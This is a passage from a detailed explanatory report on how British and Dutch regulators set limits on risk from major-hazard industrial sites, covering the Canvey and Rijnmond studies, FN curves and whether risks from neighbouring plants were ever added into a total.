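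The HSE was criticised at a public inquiry in 1981 for not quantifying risk, and responded by developing RISKAT, a computer program that estimates the yearly chance of a person at a given place receiving at least a "dangerous dose" of poison, heat or blast. Such a dose would kill some susceptible people and severely distress or injure most of the rest, so this measure differs from the chance of death used at Canvey. RISKAT generally applies one standard set of failure rates to all plants, so results for neighbouring plants would have been fairly consistent, and adding them would have taken much less work than in 1978. The HSE used the program mainly to advise councils about building near individual installations.

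### From 1,500 casualties to 50 deaths

The HSE wrote its paper on tolerability because Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, asked it to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The paper defined a tolerable risk as one that people live with for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where possible. To decide what chance of a very large nuclear accident might be tolerable, the HSE used other disasters for comparison, with Canvey as the main one.

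The HSE compared the Canvey risk with that of the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. It concluded from these "rough comparisons" that society would tolerate a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year of a major disaster where there was little choice, but would aim for less than 1 in 5,000. It added that people might reasonably demand a lower risk where they had some choice about accepting the hazard, as with nuclear power.

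An appendix describes how the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised the HSE's parent commission, used Canvey to set a limit for the transport of dangerous goods through ports and by road and rail. The committee used the second Canvey report to set the just tolerable risk at an accident killing 500 people once in 5,000 years. It then drew a line through that point on the FN graph with a slope of minus one, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The limit applied to the risk to a local community.

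HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) introduced the general criterion. It proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at "a single major industrial activity" should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The HSE said that it had based its criteria on the risk society was prepared to tolerate around the installations at Canvey, but it is less clear how it got from Canvey to 50 deaths.

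| Source of the figure | Whose risk it covers | Size of accident | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 estimate, after improvements | All existing plants at Canvey and Thurrock | More than 1,500 deaths | 1 in 3,300 |
| The HSE's description of Canvey in 1992 | The installations at Canvey | More than 1,500 casualties | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Transport committee's limit, 1991 | All relevant risk to a local community | 500 deaths | 1 in 5,000 |
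| The HSE's criterion, 2001 | A single major industrial activity | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 |

The frequency stayed at 1 in 5,000 a year, while the size of the accident fell from 1,500 casualties to 500 deaths and then to 50 deaths. The first change would make sense if about a third of the casualties died, though the HSE does not say that the committee reasoned this way. The second change made the limit ten times stricter. The committee's line allowed an accident killing 50 people once in 500 years, and the 2001 criterion allows it once in 5,000 years.

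The two limits may differ by a factor of ten because society has more choice about accepting some hazards than others. In 1992 the HSE grouped Canvey with risks that society has little choice but to accept, and suggested asking for a lower order of risk elsewhere. An order of magnitude usually means a factor of ten. In 2001 the HSE said that its criterion was meant particularly for accidents "where there is some choice whether to accept the hazard or not". But it did not give this as its reason, and may have had another.

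Using Canvey to find any limit is also problematic. The HSE wrote in 2001 that ministers had deemed the improved risk "just tolerable". But the HSE had set no limit in 1978, and in 1979 the government defended the outcome as an improvement on the past. Accepting a risk shows only that the limit is at least that high, and it could be much higher. Ministers might have accepted twice the risk at Canvey, given the cost of closing the plants. Many islanders never accepted the risk.

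The limit also depends on which Canvey estimate one uses. Ministers decided that the plants could stay in response to the first report, whose figures were higher than those of the second. When the analysts lowered their estimate of the risk at Canvey, they also lowered the limit for other sites, although ministers had not become less willing to tolerate the plants. This would not matter if every later assessment used the second report's method, but RISKAT and the operators' assessments used other models and failure rates.

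### One allowance for each site

In a footnote to the 2001 criterion, the HSE defined a single major industrial activity as one "from which risk is assessed as a whole". Its examples were a cross-country pipeline, a railway line that carries dangerous goods, and all the chemical manufacturing and storage units that one company controls in one location or within a site boundary. The definition could be read to cover several operators inside one fence. Elsewhere the HSE mentioned a chemical "site or complex" next to a housing estate, which might also suggest a group of plants. But the refineries, tank farms and gas terminals along the Thames belonged to different companies on separate sites, so under the most natural reading each would have been a separate activity, and the cluster from which the HSE took its figure would not have counted as a single source.

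If each site has its own risk limit, the total risk allowed in an area grows with the number of sites. Seven companies ran existing plants at Canvey and Thurrock in 1978. If each had been exactly at the 2001 limit, with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident killing 50 or more people, their combined chance would have been 7 in 5,000, or about 1 in 700 a year. Over fifty years, the chance of such an accident would be 7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single site at the limit.

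The lower number of deaths in the 2001 limit makes up for some of this. If that limit is extended with the committee's slope of minus one, each site may have an accident killing 500 people once in 50,000 years. Seven sites together would reach about 1 in 7,100 a year, which is still within the committee's 1 in 5,000 for a local community. Intentionally or not, the regulator left room for about ten neighbouring sites at their individual limits before their combined risk matched what it had said Canvey could just tolerate.

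This only works if each site's risks follow the slope. In 2001 the HSE published only a single point, and readers had to consult another reference to learn how to extend it. A site whose only possible accident would kill 600 people, with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, would meet the criterion for 50 deaths or more, because no other accident there would count towards it. Two such neighbouring sites would together exceed the committee's limit for a community between them.

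Limits on individual risk have the same gap. The HSE kept a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk to any member of the public from any large industrial plant. The 1978 estimate for Canvey's existing plants together, after improvements, was 1.3 in 10,000. British Gas, the largest contributor, would have accounted for about a third of that. On those figures, all seven companies would have met the limit separately, although the cluster would have exceeded it if judged as a single plant.

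Between 1988 and 1992 the HSE considered both ways of setting such a limit for nuclear power. The first edition of its tolerability paper suggested that a whole programme of modern reactors should have no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. This was a risk budget, although the HSE did not call it one. Split equally among 20 reactors, it would have allowed each a 1 in 200,000 chance of such an accident per year.

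The revised edition dropped this. The HSE still held that there must be "some maximum" number of reactors, since an accident could happen at any of them and the total risk was what mattered. But it did not know how risky future designs would be. Decisions about new stations would come one at a time, and competing electricity companies might make different proposals. The HSE therefore chose to limit the chance of a major accident at each plant and to use broad judgement to take account of the total.

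Those practical reasons also apply to chemical plants. A fixed total is hard to manage when the regulator does not know how many firms will want a share. The first firm may use most of it, and a later one with a safer design may find nothing left. With a limit for each plant, every applicant knows what it has to achieve, but the public's risk grows with the number of plants.

The transport committee tried to deal with scale in another way. It divided the risk at Canvey by the tonnage of dangerous substances handled there, then multiplied the result by the tonnage at another port to get a "scrutiny level" for that port. A port with half of Canvey's traffic would deserve a closer look if its risk rose above half the Canvey line, even if it stayed under the fixed limit. For a port with twice the traffic, the scrutiny level would be above the limit, so only the limit would count. The committee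 made the same calculation for the whole of Britain but could not decide whether the national risk also became intolerable at the resulting level.

British regulators added up the risks from many sources more than once after Canvey, including the risks from all road and rail traffic in the country, but they did so for the movement of dangerous goods and not for neighbouring factories.

### Fifty sites above the criterion

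In 1999 the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) began requiring operators of the larger sites to describe the possible effects of accidents, including how many people an accident could harm. The HSE used this information to estimate the societal risk around every major-hazard site. About 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the 2001 criterion (O'Donnell, *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, 2009). *Societal risk seminar* (2009), an HSE notice for a meeting with industry, gives about 55 as the number of sites likely to need new policies on planning and on-site safety, based on estimates made between 2001 and 2004.

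The count compared each site with the limit separately. Two neighbouring sites, each at 60 per cent of the limit, would both be among the roughly 1,350 that met it, though their combined frequency would be 20 per cent above it. The published figure therefore does not help in estimating how many clusters exceed the limit, which could be more or fewer than the number of individual sites that do.

A site that exceeded the criterion did not have to close. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, told inspectors not to enforce reductions in risk that was purely societal. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", in effect the duty in the 1974 Act. Operators were to make cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily, and larger ones might follow when old plant needed replacing. The same guidance described societal risk above the boundary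 as "uncomfortably high", where the 2001 document had said "intolerable". It also converted the criterion into expected deaths, using a slope of minus one, which puts the boundary at about 0.075 deaths a year. Seven sites at that boundary would together cause about one death every two years on average.

In 2007 the government began to consider a firmer approach to societal risk. HSE's *Summary of Responses to the Consultation Paper* says that on 2 April the HSE published a consultation paper for a group of government departments. It proposed taking societal risk into account when assessing safety measures at major-hazard sites and when making decisions about building near them. The proposals addressed a weakness in the planning system. O'Donnell explains that when a council asked about a new housing estate, the HSE considered how many people would live there and how vulnerable they would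 be, but not how many people already lived nearby.

Risk can therefore add up through new houses near a plant as well as new plants near houses. The HSE admitted in 1992 that each new development added very little to the national risk, but uncontrolled development would add up to a significant amount. It had assessed over 5,000 cases in the previous fifteen years.

The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire in December 2005 made the work more urgent. Several operators had tanks at the depot, which was beside an industrial estate. The board that investigated the accident, the MIIB, published its own planning advice, *Recommendations on land use*, after commissioning consultants to develop a risk-based approach to building around fuel stores.

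The HSE tested its ideas in three council areas that contained seven major-hazard sites. It estimated societal risk for the current population and for the population that local plans would bring. One trial map coloured each one-hectare square by expected deaths, with red for more than 0.01 deaths a year. Such a map could easily cover several operators' sites.

The project also had to decide whether to give extra weight to large accidents. O'Donnell warns that this could encourage "salami slicing", in which a developer divides a scheme into small pieces. If an accident's weight rises with the square of the deaths, one that kills 100 people scores 10,000, but ten separate assessments of ten deaths each add up to only 1,000. Splitting a cluster into separate sites can hide risk in the same way when one event could strike several of them. The reviewers found little evidence that the public dislikes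 large accidents simply because of their size, and most opinion was against including such a weight.

Another measure under consideration was "area specific societal risk", which would have shown the danger to an area on a map. The project team judged it technically weak and thought it would not give planners the information they needed. The HSE planned to introduce a new system in 2010 or 2011, if the other departments agreed. *Societal Risk*, an HSE briefing for its technical advisers, had already described a series of problems that would have to be solved before any such system could work.

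### What British rules ask of neighbouring sites

The current COMAH regulations, which date from 2015, require operators of upper-tier sites to submit a safety report and show that they have taken all necessary measures to protect people and the environment. The HSE and its partner regulators must also identify "domino groups", which are sites so close together that an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or more serious. Members of a group must exchange information, take the overall hazard into account in their safety reports and emergency plans, and cooperate in informing the public.

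This addresses the 1978 report's complaint that no company had systematically studied how its accidents might affect the surroundings. The withdrawn guidance advised an operator to show in its safety report which nearby hazardous installations might cause an accident on its site or be affected by one there. But these rules are concerned with neighbouring plants mainly because they might start or spread an accident. Two plants that threaten the same street need not form a domino group if neither could damage the other. Members of a group have to share information, but they do not have to calculate the total risk or keep it below a limit.

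The test of reasonable practicability also applies site by site. An operator must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In 2008 the HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. A device that lasts twenty years and prevents one death per thousand years prevents 0.02 deaths, a benefit worth £33,000. If the risk is low, the operator might have to spend only one or two times the benefit. If the risk is close to the limit, it might have to spend up to ten times the benefit, or £330,000. An operator that considers only its own plant's risk may therefore install fewer safety measures than one that owned every plant in the area, even though local residents face the same total risk in both cases.

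Planning advice has the same weakness. The HSE drew its risk zones around each installation separately. For most housing, it advised against a significant development where the yearly chance of a dangerous dose was above 10 in a million, and raised no objection below 1 in a million. Between the two, it looked more closely at the size of the scheme and the people who would live there. If a field faced a risk of 0.8 in a million from each of three nearby installations, the HSE would not have objected, but it would have looked more closely if a single site had imposed the combined risk of 2.4 in a million.

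## What did the Rijnmond study measure, and did it produce a total for the area?

The Rijnmond study estimated the risks from six installations but produced no total for the area. The local authority wanted a figure for the whole harbour, but first it had to find out whether engineers could calculate such risks in a way that officials and companies would both trust.

### The dispute behind the study

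Rijnmond was about 40 kilometres long and 15 wide, more than ten times the size of the area studied at Canvey, according to an extract from Lees's handbook on GlobalSpec. About a million people lived there, beside the largest harbour in the world and five refineries that could process 81 million tonnes of oil a year.

Two explosions had alarmed the Dutch, one at a chemical works at Flixborough in England in 1974 and one at Beek in the southern Netherlands in 1975. The Dutch company DSM owned the Beek plant and part of the Flixborough one. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* recounts that the damage went far beyond what experts had expected. Also in 1975, during a public debate about letting large tankers of liquefied natural gas (LNG) into Rotterdam, people imagined gas clouds exploding with the force of an atomic bomb. Calculating the risk appealed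 partly because it might bring this debate back to realistic proportions.

In 1976 the Rijnmond Public Authority, the area's local government, issued a first note on industrial hazards, which companies strongly criticised. In response, a commission was set up called COVO, a Dutch abbreviation referring to the safety of people living near the plants. The Rijnmond authority and the Labour Inspectorate, part of the Ministry of Social Affairs, both sat on it. A steering committee managed the study, and industry took part.

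Cremer and Warner, the British consultants who also published the critique of the Canvey figures, did the calculations. The Battelle Institute in Frankfurt reviewed their methods as a "counter expertise", a second opinion from a rival firm. The Rijnmond authority arranged this review during the study and published the objections in 1982, whereas the Canvey critics responded after the regulator had published its estimates.

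### Six installations chosen for variety

According to the Rijnmond Public Authority, the organisers chose installations that illustrated the materials and technologies in the area, including toxic and flammable substances, very cold liquids and storage under pressure. Five were stores of chlorine, ammonia, LNG, propylene and acrylonitrile, a poisonous and flammable liquid used to make plastics. The sixth was a refinery unit that removed sulphur from oil.

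This was a sensible choice for a trial of methods, because each installation tested a different part of the calculation. The risk from the chlorine store, for example, depended on how far a poisonous cloud stays deadly, and the risk from the LNG store on how fast a very cold liquid boils after a spill.

The six installations were a poor basis for estimating the area's total risk, because they were chosen to differ from one another and didn't represent the rest. If analysts had drawn six at random from a complete list, they could have multiplied the average risk by the number on the list to get a very rough total. Rijnmond did not yet have a complete list.

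### From a spill of LNG to a curve

A tank of LNG illustrates such an analysis. The figures are invented, but the steps are those of the full or "classical" method that Cox and Comer describe. Cox knew the study well, having co-written a conference paper about it in 1980.

The analysts first list the ways the tank and its pipes could fail. They use checklists, an inventory of the dangerous materials, and a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through the plant asking what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature went wrong. These failures range from the collapse of the whole tank to a leaking flange. A hole in a pipe can be any size, so the analysts pick a few typical sizes and give each one the combined frequency of all the holes it represents. They have to avoid gaps and overlaps, which would leave out some of the risk or count it twice.

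Next the analysts estimate how often each failure happens, and safety equipment can split one failure into two cases. If a pipe breaks once in 100,000 years and its shut-off valve fails to close one time in a hundred, they enter a short release 9.9 times per million years and a long one 0.1 times per million years. For accidents that depend on control systems, the COVO analysts drew fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

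They then calculate how much liquid escapes, how fast it evaporates and how far the gas drifts in each kind of weather. A cloud of natural gas does most of its harm if it ignites, so they next estimate where that would happen.

Suppose that a large release has a frequency of 100 in ten million a year, and that the wind blows towards some houses, in the right weather, 5 per cent of the time. That leaves 5 in ten million. On its way the cloud crosses a road, where it has a 10 per cent chance of igniting, and then a workshop, where a cloud that is still unlit has a 20 per cent chance. If it reaches the houses, the chance there is 50 per cent. The frequency of a fire at the houses is therefore

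5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.8 in ten million a year

The cloud ignites at the road with a frequency of 0.5 in ten million and at the workshop with a frequency of 0.9 in ten million. It thins out without burning with a frequency of 1.8 in ten million. The analysts then use these frequencies to build the risk contours and the FN curve, as they would for a toxic gas.

In a cluster of plants, the chance of ignition depends on the neighbours. Suppose another operator builds a furnace beside the road, raising the chance of ignition there from 10 to 60 per cent. The frequency of a fire at the houses falls to 0.8 in ten million, although nothing has changed at the LNG tank. Fires at the road become six times as frequent, and the people exposed to them now include the new operator's staff. Adding a risk assessment for the furnace to the old one for the tank would overstate the tank's danger to the houses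 and understate its danger to the workers. Overlaying risk contours is accurate only if analysts have updated each plant's contours for the plants around it.

### Separate results for workers and residents

COVO presented its results as risk contours, FN curves and average deaths per year. The final tables of the main report give average yearly deaths separately for employees and the surrounding population. Adding up these expected deaths for the six installations would give a total, but it would leave out the rest of the harbour and so would not be comparable with the totals for Canvey.

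FN curves for workers and residents are harder to add. An accident that kills eight workers and seven residents kills fifteen people, but on separate curves it counts as one accident with eight deaths and another with seven, so it appears on neither curve as an accident with ten or more deaths. Cox and Comer thought there was a strong case for including employees and residents together in group risk, since many accidents would harm both.

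The main purpose of COVO was to evaluate the techniques of risk assessment on real plants. Cox and Comer report that by the end, the full method was clearly much too laborious to apply to all the installations in Rijnmond. Of COVO and the Canvey study, only Canvey covered a whole industrial area. *Introduction of the concept of risk* describes COVO as the first quantitative assessment of the industrial risks to people living near chemical industry parks, but also notes that the Canvey study came earlier.

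### What the second set of experts disputed

Battelle agreed with most of Cremer and Warner's models for the consequences of accidents. Its remaining objections appear in the Rijnmond Public Authority's *Review of Specific Calculation Methods for the Rijnmond Safety Study*. The second column below shows how accepting each objection would probably have changed the calculated risk. Some of these effects come from Battelle and others are inferred.

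| Battelle's objection | Probable effect on the calculated risk |
|---|---|
| The study left out two accidents: a tank of acrylonitrile or LNG failing together with the wall around it, and an acrylonitrile tank bursting in a runaway reaction | Higher |
| It should have used another formula for escaping mixtures of liquid and gas | Lower in many cases |
| It underestimated the uncertainty about the temperature of an ammonia cloud and about how much air mixes in when a pressurised tank bursts | A wider range |
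| Nobody had tested its model of heavy gas at the low concentrations that matter for poisons | Unclear, and only for the rupture of the chlorine tank |
| It did not treat the local terrain in detail | Lower in most cases |
| It did not estimate people's chances of smelling a toxic cloud and escaping | Lower |
| Its model of an explosion in a flat, heavy cloud was unrealistic | Little change under the study's own rule for counting deaths |

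More of the objections point towards a lower risk than a higher one, but the overall error could still go either way, because the omitted accidents could be very large. One of them is a tank collapse that also breaches the bund, the wall built around a storage tank to hold its contents if it fails. Battelle saw no physical or statistical reason for leaving this accident out. Suppose that a tank collapses once in a million years and that its bund has a one in a thousand chance of being breached at any given time. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in a billion years, which an analyst might reasonably ignore. But if the wave of liquid from a collapsing tank would break the bund one time in ten, the combined accident happens once in ten million years, a hundred times as often.

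How much the dispute about explosion models matters depends on which harms are counted. Cremer and Warner assumed that a blast kills everybody indoors wherever its pressure exceeds 0.3 bar. Under that rule, the choice of model made no significant difference to the cases Battelle examined. If the study had also counted people hurt by broken windows, which break at much lower pressures and so much further away, its explosion model would have greatly overestimated the harm.

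Battelle concluded that Cremer and Warner had underestimated the overall uncertainty. Even the tenfold margin of error that Cox and Comer reported would have made a total for the area very imprecise.

Later analysts in Rijnmond acted on some of these doubts. *A Risk Assessment Model Applied to Transportation Problems*, written by Harris and Roodbol in the mid-1980s, explains that COVO had used a United States Coast Guard formula for the chance that chlorine kills. When analysts checked the formula against well-documented accidents, it predicted too many deaths in most cases. The authority's project committee adopted a new formula, which gives the same chance of death at slightly higher concentrations. The new model also allowed for people escaping or taking shelter, as Battelle had wanted. Harris and Roodbol thought it would be very unnatural for people to stand still in a chlorine cloud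 for half an hour, but admitted that the size of the allowance was uncertain.

### An inventory and a cheaper method

The authority's next project was IGOR, which aimed to list every installation in Rijnmond that could cause a major accident. A complete list would not give the area's total risk, so the project's steering committee commissioned a study of cheaper ways to calculate it. Cox and Comer of the consultancy Technica based their 1982 paper on that study.

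They measured effort in person-days per plant unit. A plant unit is one distinct part of a plant, such as a group of storage spheres or the furnace section of a cracker. A typical full analysis took 25 person-days per unit. The last column below applies their estimates to an imaginary area with 1,000 units.

| Method | Person-days to set up | Person-days per unit | Person-days for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
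| Full analysis | 0 | 25 | 25,000 |
| Simplified analysis, grouping similar failures | 180 | 3.5 | 3,680 |
| Simplified analysis, using standard failures | 190 | 2.6 | 2,790 |
| Correlation with several plant characteristics | 350 | 2.2 | 2,550 |
| Correlation with two plant characteristics | 180 | 1.3 | 1,480 |

The full analysis of 1,000 units would take one person about 114 years at 220 working days a year. The simplified analysis with standard failures takes less work than the full one from the ninth unit onwards.

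In that version, analysts calculate the consequences of a set of standard accidents once, in all kinds of weather. For each possible failure at a real plant, they do one short calculation, such as how far the gas would travel in standard weather, and use the result to pick the closest standard accident. A computer then combines the failure rates with the local wind, population and ignition sources. In Cox and Comer's plan, the program works through the failures in each unit, the units in each plant and finally all the plants, and could print the results at each level. COVO had not calculated a total for all the plants together. The program would do so, and would also show how much of the total came from each plant.

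The two-characteristic method is cruder but useful for understanding clusters. It describes each unit by its unreliability, meaning how often it has a dangerous accident, and its hazard potential, meaning how far the harm can reach. Analysts estimate unreliability mostly by counting tanks, pipes and hoses, and hazard potential from the materials and quantities on site. Unreliability mainly determines the level of risk at the centre of the plant, while hazard potential determines how far the risk extends. An old works with many small, leaky tanks could therefore pose a high risk within its own fence without endangering any residents who are also at risk from neighbouring plants. A single huge storage sphere that hardly ever fails could add a small risk to every street in the district.

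Cox and Comer recommended the simplified analysis for particular plants or complexes, and the two-characteristic method for ranking hazards or surveying very large numbers of plants. They advised against correlating risk with more characteristics, because the method was expensive to set up, might not work, and modelled accidents in a way that people without technical training would not find credible. They expected the simplified analysis to lose little accuracy, because fewer steps mean fewer chances for mistakes. They were consultants who made this judgement before anyone had built the full system, which their firm went on to develop.

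Since nobody could examine every valve in Rijnmond, the analysts would use average failure rates for each type of equipment. Cox and Comer's first priority was to get the rates right relative to one another, so that each type of plant received its proper share of the risk. The absolute level came second. That order suits an authority deciding where to direct its effort better than one applying a fixed limit. If every rate is half what it should be, the shares are still correct, but the total is half the true figure and may fall below a limit that the real risk exceeds.

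Average failure rates also make a badly run plant look the same as a well-run one. Cox and Comer suggested a "management factor", based on a site visit that would award points for things such as training, maintenance records and permits to work. A poor score would raise all of a plant's failure rates by the same proportion. Nobody had yet done the research needed to set the size of the adjustment, and a plant's management can change much faster than its tanks.

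### Adding up the chlorine and the ammonia

The Rijnmond authority's environmental department and the Dutch environment ministry paid for the method's development, and Technica turned it into a computer program called SAFETI. Harris and Roodbol say that the aim was still to assess the whole inventory of hazardous material in the area. The sum in their paper covers the transport of chlorine and ammonia by sea, barge, road, rail and pipeline.

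One company made chlorine at Botlek in the harbour, but local demand greatly exceeded its output, so trains brought in about 154,000 tonnes a year. They ran only between midnight and 6 a.m., at no more than 60 kilometres an hour, and no other train could move in the area at the same time. The program divided the map into 100-metre squares and added risk to those with level crossings or similar hazards.

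The resulting contours ran roughly parallel to the track, with risk concentrated on the inside of bends. A house there is close to a longer stretch of line than a house beside straight track, so accidents at more points along the line could reach it. A house between several plants is similarly exposed to accidents at more than one site.

Harris and Roodbol note that analysts can add the risks of the two substances, "as is the real case", and then work out the share of each material and each means of transport. If the amount of chlorine on a route doubled, the frequency of accidents of every size would also double, provided the trains stayed the same. Harris and Roodbol had more confidence in such comparisons than in the absolute figures. In another project the authority used the program to look for routes with a lower societal risk, which only requires knowing which of two routes is worse.

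### The long life of COVO's failure rates

The failure rates from the study of six installations later shaped calculations for the whole country. According to the preface of Uijt de Haag and Ale's manual, first published in 1999, its failure frequencies for fixed installations come from COVO. The preface also says that newer studies had found different, mostly higher figures for some of them, and that the original data would be investigated in more detail. The government reissued the manual in 2005 without changing these rates.

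One of them, the failure frequency for hoses that load road tankers and rail wagons, has especially little evidence behind it. DNV's *Searching for the source of a hose leak frequency* traces its origin. The later official Dutch manual took it from Uijt de Haag and Ale, who had taken the frequency of a complete rupture from COVO's value for "lightly-stressed" hoses and assumed that smaller leaks were ten times as frequent. An operator with more heavily stressed hoses would still use the same number in its assessment.

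The COVO analysts had to use judgement. *Introduction of the concept of risk*, citing Pasman's *History of Dutch process equipment failure frequencies and the purple book* (2011), explains that the first generation of Dutch models had limited data on component failures, and that experts extended those data to cover equipment such as pressure vessels. In 1982 Cox and Comer listed COVO and Canvey among the possible sources of failure rates for their own method. Two later studies may therefore agree because both took figures from the same earlier one. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006) examined the history of the Dutch figures to judge how credible they were for planning decisions, and proposed a way to revise them.

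Standard rates make the assessments of different plants consistent enough to add, but they also keep the errors from cancelling out. Suppose ten plants contribute equally to the calculated risk at a house, and each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If ten teams made independent errors, some of those errors would offset each other in the total. If all ten teams took the same wrong rate from the same manual, the total would be wrong by the full factor of three. If the correct rate were three times higher, a calculated total of 0.4 in a million a year would mean a real risk of 1.2 in a million, which is above the Dutch limit for homes near a single site.

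## How did Dutch policy limit one source of risk and the sum of all sources?

Dutch governments limited the yearly risk from one source to one in a million, and for a time also had a higher limit for all sources together. The single-source limit became binding law for industrial sites in 2004, but the combined limit never became binding. The limits began with a dispute over a car fuel.

### Fuel stations and the first limits

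Oil exporters used to burn off much of their liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) at the wells, but after the 1973 oil crisis they charged for the whole barrel, so the oil companies looked for ways to sell the LPG. Low Dutch taxes made it popular with motorists, and applications for LPG filling stations rose sharply. In 1978 a road tanker exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain and killed more than 200 people. That December another blew up at a filling station in the Dutch town of Wijchen, where the driver's quick reaction prevented casualties. Ale (2023), who took part in the events, recounts them in *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands*.

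The environmental inspectorate responded with a simple zoning rule for new stations. It allowed no houses within 25 metres of the storage tank or filling point, two between 25 and 50 metres, eight between 50 and 100 metres, fifteen between 100 and 150 metres, and any number beyond that. The inspectorate had not yet worked out how often a tank might burst.

The government asked TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to study the whole LPG chain from import to use. TNO's 1983 report used three measures: expected deaths, individual risk and societal risk. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, individual and societal risk became the basis of the 2004 rules.

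Meanwhile a government committee on LPG had run into the problem that if safety alone decides, the best choice is always to have no LPG at all. Any other choice means accepting some remaining risk. In 1981 the authorities had to accept such a risk for an American company in Bergen op Zoom, which could not have survived commercially otherwise. They reached an arrangement using the methods of the COVO study of Rijnmond.

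The committee's chairman then asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop at some point. It could stop if the government set limits that applied to any hazardous activity, as it already did for pollution. The first limits for individual and societal risk appeared in a memorandum on LPG sent to parliament on 2 February 1984.

Limits on a single source suit filling stations because a typical station stands among houses, with no refinery or chemical works nearby. Its own risk is therefore close to the total accident risk for the neighbours. In a harbour, the risk from one site may be only a small part of the total.

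The memorandum was government policy, not law, and carrying it out cost money. About 800 stations exceeded the limits, but the authorities dealt with only 204. The ministry decided to close its department for such risks because it considered the problem solved, but reversed the decision after the disasters of late 1984 at an LPG depot in Mexico City and a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India.

### One in a million, and a line for societal risk

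The maximum that Dutch policy settled on for individual risk was one in a million a year. For societal risk it used the line that Uijt de Haag and Ale later put in their manual:

F = 10⁻³ / N², for accidents with ten or more deaths

An accident that kills ten or more people may therefore happen at most once in 100,000 years, one that kills a hundred or more once in ten million years, and one that kills a thousand or more once in a billion years. Because the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare, whereas under the British slope of minus one it has to be only ten times as rare. Ale explains that the policymakers wanted the rule to reflect their observation that the public, in judging major accidents, gives much more weight to the size of the consequences than to the probability.

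At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is also 500 times stricter than the British criterion of 2001. It allows one accident in 2.5 million years, compared with one in 5,000 years in Britain.

The origin of one in a million is less clear. *Introduction of the concept of risk* collects several explanations. Some writers compared the figure with the risk from natural hazards such as floods, earthquakes and lightning. In 1972 Buschmann, a consultant at the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs, calculated a lower figure from the risk of flooding. The Dutch had accepted a flood once in 10,000 years, and about one person in a thousand would die in it, which gives a risk of 0.1 in a million a year. He considered that negligible. Van Trier told a Dutch safety congress in 1975 that one in a million was generally accepted for risks that people take voluntarily, and that involuntary risks should be a thousand times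 lower. The government ended up applying his figure for voluntary risks to people who had not chosen the risk. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the number largely symbolic.

Dutch officials usually justified the limit by comparing it with the death rate of children aged ten to fourteen, the age group least likely to die. Their chance of dying from any cause was about 100 in a million a year, and a source at the limit would raise it by 1 per cent.

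### The limit for all sources together

In *Premises for Risk Management*, the government tried to apply one approach to all kinds of environmental risk. A preliminary version came out with the environmental programme for 1986 to 1990, and the full version accompanied the first National Environmental Policy Plan of 1988–89. Ale gives three aims: government agencies would express risks in comparable measures with common maximums, large accidents would count for more, and a policy agreed in parliament would end the long legal fights between neighbours and applicants over each new permit.

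The policy set the maximum risk from each source at one in a million a year. The limit for all sources together is usually ten times higher, at 1 in 100,000 a year. The use of two limits is clearest for radiation and toxic substances, which people are often exposed to from several sources at once. One source may add 1 per cent to the children's death rate, and all sources together may add 10 per cent.

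The limit for all sources together was ten times the limit for one, so ten sources could each impose their maximum risk on the same place without exceeding the total limit. Few homes are at the limit of even one source, so a resident could live among many more than ten and still be under the total limit. But the total can exceed its limit where a large number of sources each come close to their own. If fifteen sites each imposed a risk of 0.8 in a million on the same street, all fifteen would meet the single-source limit, but the total would be 12 in a million, above the limit of 10 in a million.

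The limit for a single source is also easier to check than the limit for the total. An official can judge one operator against the one-in-a-million limit without knowing anything about its neighbours. Checking the total requires an estimate of the risk from every source, and it is not obvious who should make that estimate or who should act if the total exceeds the limit.

The IAEA's *Manual for the Classification and Prioritization of Risk from Major Accidents* (1991), a draft prepared with an official of the Dutch environment ministry, says that a cumulative assessment of a large industrial area should ideally include a detailed analysis of every facility and its activities, but that many authorities would lack the time and money. It therefore offers a quick method that sorts hazards into classes of probability and consequence to show which ones to study first. The manual warns users not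 to compare the results with any standard of acceptable risk, so the method could not be used to enforce a limit on an area's total risk.

The figure of 10 in a million also served as a temporary limit on the risk from a single plant to homes that already stood near it. *Risk assessment in the Netherlands* (Beroggi, Abbas and colleagues, 1997) notes that the policy had different thresholds for existing and new hazards. A Dutch document that mentions 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure, may therefore be referring to this temporary limit and not to the limit for all sources combined.

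### What became of the total and the negligible level

Officials applied the cumulative approach most directly to radiation. Vaas, Blaauboer and Leenhouts (1990), in *Cumulatie in de blootstelling aan bronnen van ioniserende straling* ("cumulation in the exposure to sources of ionising radiation"), found that some sources, including the discharges of a phosphorus plant, exceeded the one-in-a-million maximum even on their own. In the mid-1990s the environment minister stopped fitting radiation into the general risk policy. Critics in parliament feared that other industries would take this as a reason to bargain over their own limits.

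Later Dutch radiation rules still had two levels, a dose of 1 millisievert a year from all sources and a tenth of that from a single site. At the usual estimate of about a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, these doses carry a risk of 50 and 5 in a million a year. Both levels were about five times those in the 1989 policy. For industrial accidents, the government never turned the figure for combined risk into a rule.

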